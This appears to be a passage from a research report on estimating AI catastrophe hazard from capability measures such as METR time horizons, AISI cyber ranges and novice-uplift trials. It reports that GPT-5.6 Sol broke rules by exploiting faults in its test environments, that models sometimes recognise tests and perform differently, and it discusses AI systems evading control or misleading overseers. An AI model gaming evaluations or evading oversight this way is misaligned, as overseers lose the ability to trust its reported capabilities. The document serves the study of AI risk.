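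But METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom scarce, and a single mistake seldom has serious consequences. An AI system trying to evade human control would face people trying to stop it, and one mistake might alert them. A horizon measured on METR's tasks may therefore overstate what the system could do in that situation. It could also understate the danger from a system whose main strength is persuasion or biology. The horizon also doesn't measure intent, which belongs in the separate term for propensity.

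The number of hours also depends on the suite. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the same idea to the WeirdML benchmark and gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 37.7 hours, about three times METR's figure. It gives GPT-5 14.5 hours, compared with about three hours from METR. Opus 4.6's horizon is therefore 2.6 times GPT-5's on WeirdML and about 4 times GPT-5's on METR's suite. If the hazard were proportional to the horizon, the estimated increase in hazard from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 would differ between the suites in the same way.

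Horizons look much shorter on real work inside AI companies. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. A METR-style curve through the middle of those two bands crosses 50 percent at about 2.2 hours. Success rates varied greatly by kind of work, with 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing code for running models.

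Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon on internal work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Horizons inferred from ECI and METR's results were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Part of the gap is probably because METR timed its tasks with newcomers, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster.

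A constant gap would not matter much to a hazard model. If x is the logarithm of the horizon, dividing every horizon by 33 subtracts the same amount from every x, and a different λ0 offsets this. But Naam argues that the gap is widening. If so, each doubling of the horizon on METR's suite represents less improvement at real work than the one before. If the hazard depends on skill at real work, a slope that suited earlier models would then overstate the rise in hazard for later ones.

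### Half the time, or four times in five

METR uses a 50 percent success rate because it is the easiest level to estimate. Estimating a 99 percent horizon would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50 percent standard does not address reliability at all.

How far apart the levels are depends on the shape of the success curve. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest shape. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that a system has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, counted in human time. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon is

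ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322

times the 50% horizon, or about a third. On METR's fitted curve, success is 80 percent when (t/h)^m = 1/4, so the ratio is 4^(−1/m), which is exactly a quarter when m is 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study, had horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, also a ratio of about a quarter.

The next table applies these formulas to a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

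| Success curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 48-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant chance of failure | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | 6% |
| Fitted curve, m = 1 | 3 hours | 7 minutes | 20% |
| Fitted curve, m = 0.6 | 1.2 hours | 20 seconds | 30% |

If every system had the same m, the 80% horizon would be a fixed multiple of the 50% horizon, so the choice of level would not affect the slope of a hazard model. When m varies, the choice can change how systems rank. A system with a 50% horizon of six hours and m = 1 has an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. That is longer than the 80% horizon of the system in the table's last row, even though that system's 50% horizon is twice as long.

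The right reliability level for a hazard model depends on how the harm would happen. High reliability matters most if one failed step would expose an attempt, but a low success rate may be enough if thousands of copies can each try and failures have little consequence. Suppose the average success rate on long tasks is 10 percent. If every attempt at every task has a 10 percent chance, at least one of 20 independent attempts at a task will succeed 88 percent of the time. But if the system always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, 20 attempts do no better than one. METR's results lie between these extremes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

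### The chance of failing during a task

Ord's constant chance of failure is also a hazard rate, but it measures the chance of failing at a task per minute of human work, given no failure so far, while the catastrophe hazard is the chance of a catastrophe per system-year. The two can move in opposite directions, because a system that fails less often within tasks has a longer horizon, which may make it more dangerous.

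The shape of the within-task hazard can have a large effect on the estimated catastrophe hazard. Imagine a harmful project that would take a skilled person 160 hours, with the system failing or succeeding at it as it does on METR's tasks. The chance that one attempt succeeds would be:

| 50% horizon | Constant chance of failure | Fitted curve, m = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1 in 4.3 billion | 6% |
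| 16 hours | 0.1% | 14% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 25% |
| 160 hours | 50% | 50% |

If systems make a fixed number of attempts a year, the catastrophe hazard from this project is that number times each attempt's chance of success. Going from a five-hour horizon to a 16-hour one multiplies the hazard by about four million in the first column and by 2.3 in the second. Both columns extrapolate far beyond METR's tasks, and both rank the two systems in the same order.

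Ord's model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one parameter instead of two. Zhao recounts that in January 2026 Fergus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves, in which the failure rate at time t is proportional to t^(k−1). The rate is constant when k is 1, falls over time when k is below 1 and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at 0.6 to 0.9 for the best AI models and about 0.37 for humans. The following month Ord changed his mind and concluded that the hazard rates of AI agents "systematically decline as the task goes on".

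Zhao argues that the curve cannot support this conclusion, because it averages over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of eight hours, each with a constant failure rate. The average success rate is then 71 percent at one hour, 38 percent at four hours and 25 percent at eight. A single constant failure rate that gave 71 percent at one hour would give 25 percent at four hours and 6 percent at eight. The average curve makes the failure rate appear to fall during a task, although it is constant in every task, because most of the successes at greater lengths come from the easier tasks. Ord had raised the same possibility in a 2025 footnote.

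Zhao shows that any fitted curve with m of 1 or less could come from tasks with constant failure rates. If the rate within each task follows the Weibull form and task difficulty varies in the same way at every length, the curve is compatible with every k from m upwards. For example, a curve with m = 0.8 could come from a failure rate that falls (k = 0.8), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k = 2) during a task. No amount of extra data of the same kind would distinguish these cases. In Zhao's model, the curve shows the direction of change only when m is above 1, in which case the rate must be rising.

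Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information. With a constant failure rate, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally difficult two-hour task. In the example with two kinds of tasks, both one-hour runs succeed 55 percent of the time, which is also the success rate of a single two-hour run. If the failure rate rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, and the single long run does worse than the pair. In Zhao's model the chance that two runs of length t both succeed is

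S(2^(1/k) · t)

so comparing the two curves gives an estimate of k.

Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs. No model showed clear evidence of a falling failure rate. For the five strongest models in METR's original suite, the 95 percent intervals suggested a rising rate. The newer suite gave weaker support for a rise. Zhao could test five strong models there with runs launched at different times, and three showed signs of a rising rate. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, none of ten models did. The result also depends on treating a long task as a short one continued. Long tasks may instead be harder per hour, and METR's data can't be used to check this.

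For a hazard model, the mathematical result matters more than the estimates of k. The fitted curve gives an average over tasks, but a person or AI system attempting something harmful may be able to choose a project that is easy for its length. The chance of success could then be far above the average for projects of that length.

### Where the suite runs out

METR's suite also has a ceiling. Timothy B. Lee explains that METR had trouble setting an upper bound on its estimate for Opus 4.6 because the model solved some of the hardest tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports an estimate of 12 hours with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she does not take the specific number literally.

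For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower bound of "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are that long, and when METR added the model in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite. The data on how long people take are also weakest for the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relies on estimates for the rest. Results also become more sensitive to analysis choices as models solve more of the suite, according to METR's note on modelling assumptions (2026).

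A partial remedy is to measure the horizon at a higher success level. Marcus points out that the suite still has plenty of room at 80%. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours, so a suite that becomes unreliable at 16 hours could measure two more doublings. A modeller could switch to the 80% horizon for every system, old and new, and keep a usable covariate for longer.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring rule

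A higher success level does not help if evaluators cannot agree on what counts as success. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, the model often broke the rules by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. METR detected this more often than with any other public model it tested in the same type of harness. The estimated horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts. The last two columns of the table compare the resulting hazard with that of Opus 4.6 (12 hours) for two illustrative slopes.

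| Rule-breaking attempts count as | 50% horizon | Hazard if it doubles with each doubling | Hazard if it quadruples with each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 5.9 | 35 |
| Successes | over 270 hours | over 22 | over 500 |

METR's standard method scores the attempts as failures, which puts Sol just inside the range that Opus 4.6 had already set. A modeller would then apply the safety records of earlier systems to Sol. Under either of the other two scoring rules, the same runs put Sol far outside that range, and nobody has any exposure at its level.

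METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and the interval around the 71-hour figure is 13 to 11,400 hours. Based on the general trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, METR judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research. This judgment is a reason to doubt the 270-hour figure, but it relies on other measures of capability instead of the horizon.

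None of the scoring rules is quite right for a hazard model. Counting rule-breaking attempts as successes credits Sol with long tasks that it did not do. Counting them as failures ignores its skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in its surroundings, which could matter a lot to an AI system evading control. It would be better to keep METR's standard horizon as the covariate and record the rule-breaking separately. How often a system breaks rules is a matter of propensity, and how well it finds loopholes is a further capability. The rate needs careful handling because METR thinks that the prompts and the wording of the instructions can affect it. If reviewers miss some of a later model's rule-breaking, those attempts will count as successes and lengthen its horizon.

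METR published a successor to this set of measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

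The models did much worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single horizon for Astra would hide this difference, which matters because some routes to catastrophe resemble the checkable tasks more than others do. A system breaking into a computer network soon finds out whether it has succeeded, but one trying to mislead its overseers for months would have to rely much more on judgement.

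## Do tests for dangerous capabilities track the hazard?

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure whether an AI system can carry out part of a particular harmful project, such as taking over a company's network, or help a person do so. A modeller who uses them doesn't have to assume that the ability to do harm rises with skill at ordinary coding or mathematics. But these tests produce fewer results than general benchmarks and cover fewer systems.

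*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, brought its tests closer to real harm. AISI began with public "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. These puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems and poorly represented how defenders monitor a network. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines, and based them on models of how AI could cause harm.

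### A separate hazard for each route

Hazard rates for separate routes to catastrophe add up. Over a short time dt, the chance of a catastrophe by one route is that route's rate times dt, and the chance of two catastrophes at once is too small to matter. A model with one test for hacking and one for biology could therefore be

λ = λ_cyber(x_cyber) + λ_bio(x_bio) + λ_other

where each x is the score on the relevant test. Suppose that past systems with the new system's hacking score have 100 clean system-years between them, and past systems with its biology score have 3,000. The zero-failure bounds are 0.03 and 0.001 a year, so if both hold, the two routes together add at most 0.031. Almost all of that comes from hacking, where the new system has little relevant experience behind it. A single general score would hide this difference, because it would match the new system to the same past systems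 for both routes.

Splitting the hazard also has drawbacks. Each route needs its own slope, which the modeller cannot estimate from a record without catastrophes. If nobody has a test for some route, such as misleading overseers for months, the modeller must still choose a value for λ_other, because setting it to zero would treat the route as impossible.

### An attack in 32 steps

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial exploration to takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reported the first complete solution. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May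 2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10. The newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts at "Cooling Tower", a range with industrial control systems, which the earlier version could not complete.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If three succeed, the exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from 6.7 to 65.2 percent. The chance of three or more successes would be 2.5 percent if the true rate were at the bottom of that interval, as would the chance of three or fewer if it were at the top. If the hazard were proportional to the success rate, the top of the interval would imply about ten times the hazard of the bottom.

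The interval for 6 successes in 10 attempts is 26 to 88 percent, which overlaps heavily with the first interval. If the two versions had the same success rate, a gap of at least three successes in either direction could still arise by chance about 26 percent of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely. If the model did improve, the name "Mythos Preview" refers to two systems with different capabilities, and a safety record filed under that name may mix them.

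The average number of steps uses more of the information in each attempt, but some steps are harder than others, so a six-step gap like the one between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview does not represent a fixed difference in ability. Comparisons with older models are also uneven because the token budgets differed. AISI ran Mythos Preview ten times with a budget of up to 100 million tokens, but it ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with no more than 10 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* later reported that no model had completed the range on less than 30 million, so the two older models would probably have failed to finish even if they had been considerably better.

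Two hacking tests can also rank the same model differently. In July AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on 70 short hacking tasks but did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones range. A modeller who used the short tasks would give DeepSeek V4-Pro a higher hazard than one who used the range.

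### From no successes to no failures

AISI also uses its short hacking tasks to calculate a time horizon, at an 80 percent success rate instead of METR's usual 50 percent. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

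By then the suite was almost too easy to measure the two models. Only six of its tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. It did so within the limit of 2.5 million tokens per task that AISI imposes to keep results comparable. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The limit lets AISI tell the strongest models apart, but the results understate what those models can do.

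AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the simulated company has separate corporate, management and research networks, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route in. The model starts without login details and must recover the scrambled password of the research network's administrator. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

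On December 1, 2026, AISI announced that two models had succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. But Sol and Astra scored much closer together on other tests. The last three rows below come from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, in which the security company Irregular set the models shorter challenges.

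| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% |
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Whether Sol's safety record counts as evidence about Astra depends on the route to catastrophe. The last row suggests that it largely does if the route depends on staying hidden, but the first row suggests that it does not if the route depends on breaking into a well-protected network. Zero Energy had no security staff watching for intruders, so it cannot show whether Astra would have escaped the notice of such staff. A modeller has to decide which skill limits the harm before choosing among the tests.

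Zero Energy scores went from the minimum with Sol to the maximum with Astra, so this test also has a ceiling effect. Its success rate cannot rank the two Astra models, but the time and cost of the runs can. Help Net Security reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about 2.6 times as many attempts with the newer model. Once success rates reach 100 percent, a hazard model could use cost per success as a second covariate.

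### How much a novice gains

In biology, developers worry most that a model will help someone without training make a weapon. Written tests measure this risk indirectly. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025) announced AISI's findings that leading models did better than PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

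A randomised trial measures the help directly by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. Hong and colleagues published one in February 2026, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks. In the group with AI assistance, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the group without it. These percentages are consistent with 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76.

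The trial had only nine completions, too few to show much. The completion rate with AI assistance was 0.79 times the rate without it, with an approximate 95 percent interval from 0.2 to 2.8. The result is therefore compatible with assistance cutting the rate by four fifths or nearly tripling it. Hong and colleagues afterwards fitted a statistical model that also used results on individual tasks. They estimated that assistance multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

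For a hazard model, this multiplier is more useful than a score on a knowledge test because it applies directly to the success rate of people who try. It also compounds across tasks. If a harmful project requires three such tasks in a row, each with a success rate low enough for the multiplier to apply in full, a factor of 1.4 per task becomes 2.7 for the project. The interval widens to between 0.4 and 18, so the modeller could not tell whether assistance had reduced this hazard or raised it more than tenfold.

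The trial used models from mid-2025, and developers had released much stronger ones by the time the results appeared. Even a precise result would have given the multiplier for one generation only. Estimating how the multiplier rises with capability would take similar trials on several generations. For this route, such trials are the measurement closest to the harm, but they are also the least practical to repeat for every release.

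### Why a result is a lower bound

A system that succeeds at a task can do it under those conditions, but failure may only mean that the evaluators gave it poor instructions, weak tools or too little computing time. Elicitation is the effort they put into avoiding such failures. It can make a large difference, as when a better harness nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified.

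The highest published score also depends on how much effort developers have put into raising it. Pimpale and colleagues forecast January 2026 results for Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, at 55 percent with a simple harness and 66 percent with the best public ones. They thought the gap was small probably because developers had put far less work into harnesses for Cybench than for SWE-bench Verified. If so, the 66 percent forecast was a weak guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

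By 2026, small token budgets had become a large part of the problem. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that evaluators need large budgets to see what recent models can do. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI reports that one model's 80% horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a small budget makes models fail the tasks that would distinguish the strongest models.

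Small token budgets harm a hazard model mainly because newer models gain more from extra tokens. Shortening every model's horizon by the same factor would do little harm. AISI found that over the previous year the trend in horizons was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Suppose a new system's horizon is 3 doublings ahead of an old one's at the small budget and 4.8 ahead at the large one. If the hazard doubles with each doubling of the horizon, the new system's hazard is 8 times the old one's by the first measurement and 28 times by the second. Small budgets therefore make new systems look too similar to old ones, which leads to hidden extrapolation.

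AISI's remedy is to keep raising the budget until the score stops improving. On a benchmark of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, but about 8 percent of AISI's hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. A score that has levelled off is a better estimate of what the model can do in that harness, although a better harness could still raise it. Systems may also recognise that they are being tested and perform differently, which Bengio and colleagues say has become more common.

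Even so, a system may be able to do less against a real target than the minimum it showed in a test. AISI considers the Zero Energy results minimum capabilities, and the Astra models might have done better with more support. But the range was also easier than a real target, as Help Net Security explains. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections, and an error in the network's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking into an outside machine. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the test did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own.

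### High, Critical, CB-1 and CB-2

AI developers sort test results into a few levels that determine which precautions a model needs. OpenAI has High and Critical levels for cyber capability. Anthropic has CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons, with CB-2 covering help with novel weapons. OpenAI considers a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

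A hazard model can treat each level as a category with its own hazard rate. The levels are defined in terms of harm, and small errors in a score rarely change a model's level unless the model is close to a boundary. But the hazard can vary greatly within a level. Suppose the strongest High models have eight times the hazard of the weakest, and that of 1,000 clean system-years at that level, 900 came from the weakest and 100 from the strongest. A modeller who treats the level as uniform gets a bound of 0.003 a year. If h is the bound for the weakest models, then 900h + 100 × 8h = 3, so h is about 0.0018 and the bound for the strongest is about 0.014, nearly five times the uniform figure.

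Critical combines different abilities, because one model could qualify by finding software flaws and another by planning attacks. Applying it also takes judgement, because whether Astra meets OpenAI's second condition depends partly on how well protected a target must be to count as hardened. Irregular found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", while AISI calls Zero Energy hardened and saw Astra solve it every time.

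Developers may also assign a level as a precaution. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but in August 2026 it said it could not rule out Critical for Astra. A modeller who records "cannot rule out" as Critical treats uncertainty about a capability as evidence that the model has it. Higher levels also bring stronger safeguards, so a modeller cannot use the level alone to separate the effect of capability from the effect of safeguards.

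Developers could solve most of these problems by publishing each test's score, the number of attempts, the token budget and the harness. A modeller can work out the level from these results, but not the scores from the level alone.

### Relevance against precision and coverage

AISI's April comparison on The Last Ones, a cyber range, covered nine models, while the Epoch Capabilities Index covers well over 150. For most past systems, a modeller has only the general index. For a new model whose main danger is hacking, the range is more informative if the systems that produced the safety record took the same test with similar budgets.

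Imprecision is the easiest weakness to fix. Estimating a success rate of 30 percent to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 attempts. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, those attempts would cost about $13,000, which is little for a developer or a government. A ceiling takes longer to fix because somebody has to build a new test and run the older models on it too.

Work on hacking shows that wider coverage is possible. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a series of cyber time horizons by Lyptus Research. The series goes back to models from 2019 and involved ten professional security experts. The reported doubling time is 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. A modeller could use such a series to place older systems on one scale and use the ranges to look for differences among the newest.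 Biology has no comparable series of trials, so for most systems a modeller has to rely on knowledge tests or a general index and allow for a wide range of multipliers.

Running closed and open-weight models through the same hacking tests also helps estimate the safeguards term. AISI's results suggest that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, and Haigh expects some to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. Once they do, anyone will be able to use that capability without the developer's safeguards, so the safeguarded version's clean record will no longer put an upper limit on the hazard.

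## What does measurement error do to the estimated hazard?

When a test has only ten attempts, or only five tasks longer than 16 hours, a system's measured capability can be well above or below its true capability. In a hazard model, these errors usually flatten the slope that a modeller estimates from past events, rather than averaging out. Even when there are no events to fit, they distort the observed range of capability and the estimate for a new system.

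### Classical and Berkson error

Let z be the underlying capability, x the reading and u a random error that averages zero. Under classical error,

x = z + u

where u is independent of z. Freedman (2018), in *Berkson measurement error in epidemiology*, gives the example of blood pressure, where readings vary with the instrument and from one day to the next. A benchmark score varies in a similar way with the choice of tasks and the luck of particular runs.

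Berkson error takes its name from the medical statistician Joseph Berkson, who discussed it in 1950. Here the truth varies around the recorded value:

z = x + u

where u is independent of x. This happens when someone assigns a value instead of measuring it. A laboratory worker who sets a pipette to a given volume gets slightly more or less each time, and a researcher who gives every worker in a job the average exposure for that job ignores the differences between them. A hazard modeller does the same by assigning one score to every copy of a model, although customers run the copies with different tools and effort settings.

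Predicting one measure from another also produces Berkson error. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* mentions a horizon of 40.3 hours for the launch version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, predicted from a capability index called AECI. If the prediction method is sound, true horizons will scatter around such predictions.

### Why noise flattens the slope

Suppose the true hazard rate is λ0 · exp(βz), but the modeller has only x, which contains classical error. Augustin and Schwarz (2001), in *Cox's Proportional Hazards Model under Covariate Measurement Error*, set out a result from 1982 by Ross Prentice, who later proposed the condition for surrogate endpoints:

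λ(t | x) = λ0(t) · E[exp(βz) | x, no event before t]

The hazard rate at reading x is the average true hazard rate of the systems with that reading, counting only those that have had no event so far. If events are rare, that is nearly all of them, so the modeller can ignore the last condition. Let ρ be the share of the variance in readings that is real:

ρ = var(z) / (var(z) + var(u))

If z and u are both normally distributed, then among systems with reading x, z is normal with mean μ + ρ(x − μ) and variance (1 − ρ) · var(z), where μ is the average capability of all systems. For a normal variable with mean m and variance v, the average of exp(βz) is exp(βm + β²v/2). Substituting these values and collecting everything that doesn't involve x into a constant c gives

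λ(t | x) = c · λ0(t) · exp(ρβx)

So a modeller who treats x as if it were z estimates a slope of ρβ instead of β. If the true hazard doubles with each unit of capability and 70 percent of the variance in x comes from z, the estimated multiplier is 2^0.7, or about 1.6 per unit. Over four units, the model predicts that the hazard rises by a factor of about 7 instead of 16.

The flatter slope is right, on average, for another system drawn from the same population and tested in the same way. A system with a very high reading was probably lucky as well as capable, so a reading four units higher predicts only 7 times the hazard. But developers build new systems to be stronger than the old population. If one really is four units more capable, its hazard is 16 times as high, and the prediction is too low by a factor of 2.3.

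In 1993 M. D. Hughes proposed the same correction by analogy with linear regression. His simulations showed that the bias also depended strongly on the true slope and on how many subjects had no event during the study. This fits Prentice's result. When the slope is steep and events are frequent, the most dangerous systems at each reading soon have events and drop out, and those that remain are weaker than the formula assumes. Augustin and Schwarz found the approximation fairly robust in their simulations. When the noise had as much variance as the true values, the estimated slope was about half the true slope, as the formula predicts.

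Noise also makes a slope harder to detect. Li and Ryan (2004), in *Survival Analysis With Heterogeneous Covariate Measurement Error*, derived a formula in which the number of events a study needs rises by a factor of 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.7, a study needs 43 percent more events.

If the slope changes with capability, noise in the measure can hide the change. Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, note that classical error makes a curved relationship look straighter. In *A simulation-based assessment of the ability to detect thresholds*, a study of air pollution, this flattening tended to be worse when the danger began at a higher threshold. If the hazard from AI begins only above some level of capability, a noisy measure may make the hazard appear to rise more gradually than it does.

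### When error steepens the slope

With several noisy covariates, part of one covariate's effect can appear in another's slope. Li and Ryan give an example with two covariates, which could be hacking and planning skill. The true slopes are 1 for hacking and 3.6 for planning, the skills have a correlation of 0.9, and each reading has a noise variance of 0.4 against a true variance of 1. The estimated slopes are 1.64 and 2.16. Noise in the planning score lowers the planning slope, and some of planning's effect appears in the hacking slope instead because good hackers are usually good planners.

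If the correlation is −0.9 instead, the estimated slope for hacking is −0.61, which makes a dangerous skill look protective. Even if the two skills are unrelated, a negative correlation between their errors can make one slope too steep.

A measure that compresses real differences can also make the slope too steep. Keogh and White describe readings of the form

x = ψ + θz + u

where ψ is a constant shift and θ is the change in the reading for each unit of true capability. Near a test's ceiling, θ falls below 1. The slope the modeller estimates is then approximately β multiplied by

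θ · var(z) / (θ² · var(z) + var(u))

With θ = 0.5, a true variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, this factor is 1.43, so a hazard that doubles with each unit of capability would seem to rise 2.7-fold with each unit of the measure.

The error may also depend on whether an event occurred. After an incident, investigators might test the system more thoroughly and find abilities that earlier tests missed. If nobody retests the systems without incidents, only the readings of systems with incidents go up, which makes capability look more dangerous than it is. Keogh and White warn that this kind of error can bias a slope in either direction.

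### The edge of the observed range

Even when a record contains no events, noise affects which systems look familiar. If the readings for 30 equally capable systems have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest reading will on average be about two standard deviations above the true value, and the lowest about two below. The record then appears to cover a wide range of capability, even though it covers only one level.

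METR's interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, shows how large this effect can be. If the uncertainty is log-normal, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is

σ = ln(55 / 8.5) / 3.92 = 0.48

where 3.92 is the width of a 95 percent interval in standard deviations. If all 30 systems had true horizons of 6 hours and errors of this size, the highest reading would typically be about 16 hours. A new system with an accurately measured horizon of 15 hours would fall inside the observed range, although no past system had a true horizon above 6. If the hazard were proportional to the square of the horizon, the new system's hazard would be more than six times that of any past system.

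The effect on METR's real data is probably smaller, because different models attempt the same tasks. If a task is unusually easy for its stated length, it may raise many models' readings together without widening their range. But a lucky run still raises only one model's reading. The leverage and convex-hull checks treat every reading as exact, so one lucky reading can make a new system pass.

Berkson error makes the range of values look too narrow. In a diet study that Freedman describes, researchers predicted people's potassium intake from questionnaires. True intakes, on a logarithmic scale, were almost twice as spread out as the predictions. A hazard modeller who predicts missing time horizons from a general index will also get values that are too close together, and may treat a new system as unprecedented when it isn't. Freedman corrects this by stretching the predictions until their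 spread matches that of the true values, which requires outside information about the true spread.

### What uncertainty adds to a new system's hazard

Uncertainty about a new system's capability raises its expected hazard, even if the measurement is as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose the hazard is proportional to the square of the time horizon, and a system's true horizon is equally likely to be half or double the measured one. The true hazard is then either a quarter of the hazard calculated from the measured horizon or four times it, and the average is about 2.1 times the calculated hazard.

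For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected hazard is exp(β²σ²/2) times the hazard at its mean. The table applies this formula to METR's intervals. The covariate is the logarithm of the horizon, so the hazard is proportional to the horizon when β = 1 and to the square of the horizon when β = 2. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), and the one for GPT-5.6 Sol excludes the model's rule-breaking attempts.

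| Model | 95% interval, hours | σ | Factor if β = 1 | Factor if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, early estimate | 1.8–20.4 | 0.62 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3–66 | 0.64 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8.5–55 | 0.48 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13–11,400 | 1.73 | 4.5 | 394 |

The adjustment is modest for the first three models unless the slope is steep. For Sol, the factor of 394 reflects the log-normal assumption more than Sol itself. About 94 percent of the expected hazard comes from horizons above 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work, although METR did not think Sol was significantly beyond the best existing models. In such a case, any evidence that limits how capable the system could be matters more than the formula.

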